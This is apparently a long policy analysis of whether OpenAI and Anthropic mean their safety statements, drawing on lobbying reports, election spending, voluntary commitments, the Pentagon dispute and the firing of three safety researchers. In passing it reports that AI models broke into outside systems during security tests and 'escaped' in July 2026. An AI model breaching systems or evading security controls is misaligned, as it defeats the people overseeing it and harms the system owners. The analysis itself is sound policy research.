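In the summer of 2026, the two companies with the most to lose from binding rules asked for them instead of warning about China and a patchwork of state laws. Companies therefore do not seem to use a competitiveness framing every time binding rules come close. Perhaps a company argues against a bill while it can still hope for no law at all, then argues for the version it prefers once some law looks inevitable. OpenAI's record in the states fits this explanation, as it fought SB 1047 and then endorsed the Illinois audits after California and New York had passed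 laws.

But federal rules were not inevitable in September. Trump was leading the opposition to the companies' requests and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). A company that only repeated the views of those in power would not have demanded mandatory rules that month. A cynic could reply that companies risk least by demanding rules when the president has promised to resist them. Some companies may also have been thinking about the next Congress.

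Preemption explains OpenAI's framing better than Anthropic's. OpenAI talked about China when Congress offered preemption with no duties attached, and about safety when preemption came with safety duties. Anthropic asked for rules in both periods and showed little enthusiasm for preemption in either. The December bills test OpenAI again because they withdraw the preemption it wanted. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nevertheless published a call that week for standards to keep people in control of AI. This is slight evidence against the idea that they used safety language only to bargain for preemption, but a call for standards isn't an endorsement of a bill. OpenAI's position on the MONITOR Act would be much more informative, since the bill's licence resembles the one Altman requested in 2023.

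New incidents are the explanation that best fits the dates. Both Amodei and Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Mythos had prompted them to act, so one event could have produced both the bill and the company's proposal without either causing the other. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition asking Washington for international tools to slow AI development if it began to move beyond human control (Axios' *AI's manifesto war*). OpenAI's September list came six weeks later, and its newest items, such as written notice when a model gets around security controls, match the failures disclosed in July. That match is better evidence of the incidents' influence than the dates alone.

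The petition is harder to treat as outside pressure on management, because Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. The incidents also can't account for OpenAI's June plan, Amodei's essay or Hassabis's proposal, which all appeared before the July disclosures.

Not everyone responded to the same events with a safety framing. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that open models would strengthen American developers and cybersecurity, and gathered signatures from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Four days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the real danger was a future in which a few companies and governments controlled AI. Every company may have concluded from the incidents that something was wrong, but, as with the 2025 comment letters, the remedy each proposed depended largely on its business.

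Timing can't separate these causes any further, because the Mythos findings, the House draft, the escapes, the petition and the Senate talks all fell within a few months, and the companies read and answered each other's proposals. The companies also learn about draft bills before the public does, and can choose when to publish. To separate the causes, a researcher would need the amendments that companies sent privately to the negotiators, or evidence of what their executives believed before the bills appeared. A serious incident while no bill was pending would also help, but none has occurred since the escapes began.

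### Would safety rules lose the race?

The argument that regulating AI would let China take the lead has shaped every federal proposal since 2025. It depends on several separate claims. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy this argument supports the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it on national security grounds.

Abiri disputes that an American lead would last long enough to matter, because AI is software and spreads quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A more recent estimate supports him. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That estimate uses benchmark scores for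 released models, and companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

If the lead is only three months, however, a modest delay could lose it, which is a reason to move faster. Supporters of the race argument can also say that a lead doesn't have to last if it exists at the decisive moment, such as when AI begins to accelerate its own development. Abiri answers that racing towards that moment causes countries to deploy systems they can't control, and then it matters less who gets there first.

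Abiri disputes the claim that safety rules would substantially slow American companies. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and its findings may not apply well to AI.

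How much regulation would reduce the American lead over China depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a frontier developer almost no time. If testing delayed every American release by the full 30 days in Trump's executive order, and Chinese companies faced no delay, a three-month lead in released models would shrink to about two months. It would not shrink again with the next model, because the developer could continue its research while the government ran its tests. A rule that slowed the research itself would be more serious. If American progress slowed by 10% and Chinese progress didn't change, the lead would shrink by about 36 days a year and disappear in roughly two and a half years. The claim that regulation threatens the American lead is therefore a weak argument against audits and evaluations, but a fairly strong one against the limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act.

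Some safety rules would also protect a competitive lead. A developer loses its advantage if a foreign government obtains its model weights, and both OpenAI and Anthropic want mandatory security for weights.

The race argument also holds that China would not accept similar limits. This part is the hardest to refute because nobody has tested it. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a strategic contest, and Abiri thinks this makes both governments loosen their rules out of fear of each other. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a plan for blanket licensing but still required security assessments and the filing of algorithms with the state. Those rules mostly restrict political content, though, and they don't show that Beijing would limit dangerous capabilities if Washington did.

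Abiri's reply is strongest against the argument that an American lead would make the country safer than the rules would. A model that helps someone design a virus is dangerous even if its developer is American, and removing safety checks makes it more likely that adversaries can exploit the model. The escapes of July 2026 happened at American companies that were leading the race. However, Abiri objects to giving up safety oversight altogether, which fits the 2025 moratorium well but not the choice between OpenAI's evaluation and Anthropic's veto. A lawmaker making that choice is comparing two kinds of oversight, and needs to know how much safety the veto adds and how much it slows development.

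Abiri also thinks the argument survives because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want simple stories. That may be true, but people can be right about something that benefits them, and the same premises can support regulation. In December 2026 Amodei said he would accept a pause in advanced AI development if it were verifiable and included China, which he considered unlikely. Without such a pause, he wanted democracies to "pace the frontier" with strong rules. He also wanted export controls, tighter laboratory security and action against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) to slow China enough to make that pacing feasible (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)).

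Amodei thus accepts that rules would reduce the United States' lead over China, and proposes to make up for this by using chip export controls to slow China down. His plan would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the United States already restricts chip exports, and the gap is still about three months on Raschka's figures, so the controls would have to work much better than they have so far to make up for a serious slowdown.

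## Lobbying disclosures and election spending

Companies chose to publish the letters and plans compared so far. They must file lobbying reports, but these rarely show what a company wanted. Election spending shows more, because donors have to pick groups that support some candidates and attack others.

### What counts as lobbying

*Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, defines lobbying as contact with certain federal officials on a client's behalf, plus the research and planning that supports it. A company has to name an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. Semafor reported that in June 2026 Sam Altman met the Speaker of the House, the Senate minority leader and several other Democrats in Congress. A chief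 executive can spend a day or two on such meetings without reaching the 20% threshold.

The officials covered by lobbying disclosure rules include members of Congress, their staff, White House officials and political appointees, but not most career civil servants. A company could therefore spend months discussing test methods with scientists at CAISI, the government's testing centre, without having to report the discussions.

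The reports also leave out most public relations and most state work. Spending totals based on them cover only federal lobbying (Fortune, 2026), so they would miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on the Illinois bills. States have their own disclosure systems. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI filed a *Statement of Members* (2026) under California's political disclosure rules. Finding a company's total spending requires combining records that use different definitions.

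The information companies report seems fairly reliable. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports. It estimated that filers could document the amount of money for 94% of reports and the full list of lobbyists for 80%. About 22% of reports may have omitted a lobbyist's former government posts. But the law doesn't require GAO to check whether a report covers all of a filer's lobbying, so the audit is better evidence of accuracy than of completeness.

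### Reading one of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic filed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on July 20. It reported spending $1.97 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The total is rounded to the nearest $10,000 and isn't broken down by subject, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic spent most of the money lobbying on safety testing or on its dispute with the Pentagon.

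Anthropic chose seven codes for general issue areas, covering the computer industry, science, defence, health, consumer issues, energy and labour. It listed specific issues under each code, but the lists for computers and science are identical, and the defence list repeats most of the same entries. Counting codes would therefore exaggerate how many separate subjects the company pursued.

The specific issues Anthropic lists include 12 numbered bills. Judging by their titles and Anthropic's short descriptions, three concern chips or export controls, three concern jobs and the economy, two concern children, and two concern military AI. The others are an intelligence authorization bill and one on threats to critical infrastructure. None of these appears to be a general bill on testing frontier models, although an unnumbered AI National Security Safeguards Act might come close.

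During this quarter, Anthropic proposed letting the government block unsafe releases. The House draft on frontier models also came out in June but had no bill number yet. Any lobbying on either presumably falls under the entry "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover lobbying for or against strict rules.

In the filing, the word "safety" appears only in the name of a package of children's bills, and "China" and "innovation" don't appear. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) nevertheless listed "AI safety standards" among Anthropic's priorities. That may be a fair guess about what its lobbyists discussed, but a researcher who coded the news story would record a safety framing that the filing doesn't contain.

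Anthropic listed both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments as its lobbyists' contacts, but the form doesn't require the names of officials or the number of meetings. The Pentagon is not listed, although one of the reported issues is its procurement and "Acceptable Use Policy". Anthropic may have argued its case to Congress and the White House while its lawyers dealt with the Pentagon.

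The report lists seven lobbyists and leaves the space for their former government posts blank. This is misleading to anyone who reads only one report, because filers have to give that history only when they first list a lobbyist. In its report for the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that one of the seven had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate and that another had been a House member's deputy chief of staff until January.

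OpenAI gave much less detail about the last three months of 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in spending and three issue codes, describes the issues in phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", and names no bills. For OpenAI's earlier lobbying, ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from 2023 and 2024, on AI accountability, election deepfakes, research computing and the government's own use of AI. None of them would have created the licence that Altman had asked the Senate for.

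### The rise in spending

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $1,020,000 | $1,560,000 |
| April to June 2026 | $1,200,000 | $1,970,000 |

These are the companies' own totals. Anthropic had reported only $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024, according to the disclosure database Legilist.

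*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 article from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. By its count, the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

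POGO's total is hard to reconcile with the companies' own reports. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their reports for that quarter total $4.42 million, including $1.25 million from Nvidia. POGO may have added the reports that outside lobbying firms file for each client. A company's own total should already include payments to those firms, so adding both would double-count some money. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* also gives Anthropic a higher figure for the third quarter of 2025, $1.18 million instead of $1.01 million. The growth rates should be more reliable than the totals if each publication used the same method every quarter.

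Meta spends far more on lobbying than OpenAI or Anthropic. It reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites Bloomberg for the figure). But Meta also lobbies on social media, privacy and competition law, and its reports don't show how much of the money went to AI.

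### Why the totals don't show a position

Critics often treat this money as evidence of opposition to regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's article notes that company positions vary and that some companies favour more oversight. Its quarterly total of $7.5 million combines lobbying spending by Anthropic, which wanted tighter chip export controls, and Nvidia, which sells the chips. The total would be the same whether the two companies lobbied for the same policies or against each other.

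Higher lobbying spending also does not show that a company wants stricter rules. Anthropic's spending rose as it asked for stricter rules, but it was also fighting the Pentagon, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase went to that dispute. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described the company as "flooding the zone" in Washington while the dispute was in court. OpenAI's spending rose steadily both while it was asking for preemption in return for voluntary testing and after it began asking for mandatory rules.

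Lobbying on AI has grown well beyond the frontier companies. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) summarised an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026, as disputes grew over data centres, copyright and safety. A company might spend more simply because Congress and the agencies are making more decisions that affect it.

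Meta's totals are another reason not to use lobbying money as a measure of resistance to rules. They fell from $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.99 million in the second, when the House draft and the companies' own plans appeared, and fell slightly again while senators negotiated over a power to block releases. Either Meta wasn't much worried by these proposals, or it spent less on other issues, or it relied on trade associations and election spending.

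### Comparing the reports with public statements

The filings can still support a limited test of whether a company lobbied on the subjects it emphasized in public during the same quarter.

| Quarter and company | Issues in the report | Public statement that quarter | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025, OpenAI | Copyright, infrastructure, a bill on digital replicas | State rules could help China | Weak |
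| Third quarter 2025, Anthropic | Export controls | California should pass a safety disclosure law | Weak |
| Fourth quarter 2025, OpenAI | Infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | The American lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy | Good on subject |
| First quarter 2026, Anthropic | Pentagon procurement and acceptable use, among others | The military should accept limits on its use of Claude | Good on subject |
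| Second quarter 2026, Anthropic | Export controls, cybersecurity, "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" | Government should be able to block unsafe releases | Partial |

The entries for the third quarter of 2025 come from summaries by Legis1, a service that tracks legislation and lobbying. Both weak matches involve public statements about California, which the federal reports don't cover, so they are not evidence that either company concealed anything. Anthropic emphasized safety in California while it lobbied in Washington on export controls, which it has defended both as a safety measure and as a way to keep the American lead.

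The competitiveness framing in OpenAI's October 2025 letter to the White House fits its filing quite well, but "infrastructure" would have fitted a letter about data centre safety just as well. Readers can therefore use the reports to spot a company that publicly campaigns on one subject and lobbies only on another, but not one that publicly supports a bill while privately trying to weaken it, which is the more serious accusation.

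OpenAI's vague entries make even the first kind of check difficult. On Capitol Hill in June 2026, Altman promoted mandatory federal evaluation of models. Stan lists the subjects OpenAI and Anthropic reported for that quarter as cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. A broad term such as "artificial intelligence" could cover Altman's proposal, but also nearly anything else the company might want.

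### Election spending

Companies and individuals can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which spend money to support or attack candidates but may not coordinate with them. They can also give through "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to such groups from AI companies, their leaders and their investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In April, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already reported more than $190 million, but it covered technology companies more broadly, including Meta, which has its own super PACs for state elections.

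The two groups that matter most for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic are Leading the Future and Public First Action. Leading the Future, whose founding donors include Brockman and Andreessen's venture capital firm, campaigns for light national rules in place of differing state laws, while Public First Action favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two donations, the second of them $20 million in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). If the Campaign Legal Center's total includes both donations, Anthropic contributed at most 22% of the money. So Steinhauser's "all of the money" is an exaggeration, although most of the named donors were on the other side.

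Public First Action and Leading the Future opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. The donation was part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher.

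That same month, OpenAI published a federal plan modelled partly on New York's law, and it now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported. Meanwhile, money from its president, Brockman, had helped pay for a campaign against Bores, the law's sponsor. A company isn't responsible for everything its executives do with their own money, and Brockman may disagree with OpenAI's policy staff. Timing might also explain some of the conflict, because Leading the Future began in August 2025, when OpenAI was still lobbying against California's SB 53, so the early donations matched the company's position. OpenAI's position then changed, but the group kept the money and its aims. For a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill, though, the attack on Bores probably matters more than OpenAI's later endorsement.

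Anthropic's $40 million in donations is more consistent with its public position, and is about eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Size alone doesn't make a donation a good signal. The donations are more informative than a statement of support because a company that secretly wanted no rules would be spending money on a campaign that, if it succeeded, would subject it to them.

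This reasoning fails if Anthropic expects the rules to hurt its competitors more. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect this, and quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to very large developers, so they would not hinder startups. They might hinder OpenAI and Google, if those companies had to change more than Anthropic to comply.

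The donation has also had little effect for its size so far. By mid-September, Public First Action had spent little of its money. Its spending included about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had called government oversight of AI "essential".

Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), employees fund it voluntarily and may give up to $5,000 a year each. Matching the company's $40 million in one year would take 8,000 employees giving the maximum. Because the PAC supports both parties and uses employees' money, its donations are weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants from regulation than the company's gifts to Public First Action.

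Even super PAC money is only indirect evidence of a donor's position on regulation, because candidates have positions on hundreds of subjects and a group may support someone mainly because that person is likely to win. Bores was an unusually clear case because he was known for one AI law, which both sides had reason to care about. When donors give through groups that don't disclose their names, outsiders can't compare the donations with testimony, so a company whose leaders gave this way may look more consistent than it is.

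## Whether companies have acted on their safety statements

A company's donations and endorsements show what it wants lawmakers to do. In its safety statements, the company also describes its own behaviour, and readers can compare those descriptions with what it did.

Comparing a company's safety statements with its actions rarely settles whether the company was sincere. A company that breaks a promise may never have meant it, but it may also have come to think the danger was smaller, or carried out the promise badly. It is also possible that one part of the company made the promise and another part ignored it.

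### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, two months after Altman's first Senate hearing, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

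In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for evidence up to the end of 2024 and counted only what the companies themselves had published. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

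OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon and Meta 20 each, Nvidia 15 and Apple 4. The average across all the companies scored was 53%. The order of the top four means little, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. They agreed on the other 75.6%, but about half the final scores were positive, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5.

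The average does not show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model whether or not it was that powerful.

Other scoring choices were too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because their models produced neither. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

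The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and only the first figure matches their scores for individual companies. Some companies may have withheld details of their precautions to avoid helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

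A few of the individual points are more useful signals than the total. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which any company selling a model would do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. A company with something to hide would find that harder to do. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

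The promises also had no clear end date after the administration changed. In 2025, when Senator Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained them, Altman answered only in general terms.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies

Companies made more demanding promises around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is the clearest broken promise in the public record, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

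In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

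The low scores partly reflect the standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the benchmark. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss because it requires only measures that some AI company had already put in writing. The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework suggests.

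Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" in their safety policies for major steps like pausing development, although at Seoul they had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. The language became weaker when companies moved from a joint pledge to a policy that their own staff would have to follow. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. This brings a competitiveness argument into the safety policy, because each company's standard can fall when a rival's does.

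Some companies later weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. A company might relax a threshold because its tests found a smaller risk than expected. Relaxing it shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it would look more like a retreat, but the revised text could be the same in both cases.

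California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company might therefore write less without changing its precautions, so vaguer wording after 2025 may not mean lower standards.

Independent checks would help more than better wording. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks, which is often unclear. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. That commitment is a fairly good signal for the same reason that accepting a binding audit is, but it is weaker if the company chooses the reviewer and can keep the result private.

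### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Companies' public statements can also be checked against their private requests. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had sought lighter duties under the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. The evidence came from documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests and published in June 2023.

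Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the AI Act would classify general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

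OpenAI used safety arguments to call for lighter rules. Its white paper described its safeguards at length, called its approach to risk "industry-leading" and appeared to suggest that this was reason enough to keep its systems out of the strictest category. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". However, OpenAI had a good safety reason for asking that companies be able to update a system quickly to fix a danger, without first waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

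An OpenAI spokesperson told Time that the company had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the goal of building and using AI safely. The company also said it had supported the later decision to give powerful general-purpose models their own category with fewer duties.

The case is weaker evidence of insincerity than the headline suggests. The white paper dates from two months before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences. The public calls for regulation that Perrigo contrasts with it are from 2023, so OpenAI might have changed its mind in between. Altman's remark to reporters in London in May 2023, the month of his Senate hearing, fits the accusation better. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning.

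Even these two positions can be reconciled. Altman had told Senator Hirono that he wanted licences for future models, not for what existing models could do. So OpenAI was asking for strict rules on models it had not yet built and light ones on the products it was selling. A company that mainly feared catastrophe could honestly want that, but so could one that cared only about its costs that year. Neither the white paper nor the testimony shows which motive OpenAI had, since it gave up nothing by submitting either.

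No comparable document from a later year appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that the companies' private lobbying has matched their public statements, because the American freedom-of-information law doesn't cover Congress, where OpenAI and Anthropic have since done much of their lobbying. The nearest comparison is Altman's meetings with lawmakers in June 2026, where he opposed government approval of models, in line with OpenAI's public plan.

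### Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and that on February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the term.

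Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, though he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical for national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

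Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (DW). The disagreement may have depended on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic complained that legal language in the compromise it received would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

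The consequences extended beyond the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on February 27 and March 3. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

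Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. The California court called the government's justification "slim" and found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

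Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence that it meant what it said if the company expected to lose more by refusing. Amodei's statement lists the threats, so he knew that Anthropic might be removed from the Pentagon's systems and given a designation that, he said, no American company had ever received. Whether the designation was lawful has little bearing on this.

A company that wanted only to look careful could easily have accepted the new terms and quoted Parnell's assurances. The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the disputed uses, and Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the two limits had not held back the military's use of Claude, so signing would have changed little in the short run.

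There are reasons to give Anthropic's refusal less weight as evidence. Refusing probably improved its reputation with some customers and employees. Amodei may have doubted that the government would act, since he called two of its threats "inherently contradictory", and the ban on unrelated business with contractors went further than the threats he listed. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported. Still, Anthropic was fighting the designation in November, long after it knew the consequences, and its refusal is the hardest of the acts considered here to explain as publicity.

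The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue to keep limits they have stated, at least these two. It is much weaker evidence about how the company tests its models or whether it would delay a profitable release.

Amodei also said in his statement that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That may be more than the Pentagon contract was worth, but outsiders can't check the figure. Amodei presented the decision as defending America's lead in AI, so it is evidence that Anthropic means its warnings about China.

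### OpenAI's outside evaluators and the three dismissals

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Inviting an outside investigator is a moderately good signal, because the company can't be sure what the investigator will find.

On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Outside experts responded with a letter listing conditions, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

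Less than a month later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called the matter a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

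Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account of their three different cases in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and wrote on X that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access. Before they did, she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

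All three denied leaking information to the press. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter is more cautious, saying that norms inside the company were shifting and that nobody knew where the line now was. Balesni's explanation fits Wang's case least well, since the letter says it began with an email mix-up. But Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for AI development, and a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees then popularised it, so an outsider can't rule out that her views mattered.

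The two accounts conflict mainly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said its policies were clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they were working on it. A dated copy of those policies would settle much of the disagreement. Both sides also have reasons to be selective, since the researchers are defending their reputations and companies seldom publish their evidence against people they fire.

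How much the firings should change an observer's view depends on which account is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with insincere safety statements is twice as likely as a sincere one to fire safety researchers in this way. An observer who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should lower the chance of sincerity from 50% to 33%. But if the researchers broke a clear rule, a sincere company might well have fired them too, and the observer's view should hardly change. Koch (2026), whose group helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings prove self-policing is dangerous. They don't prove that without the missing evidence, although the fear they caused among remaining staff could be harmful even if OpenAI's reasons were good.

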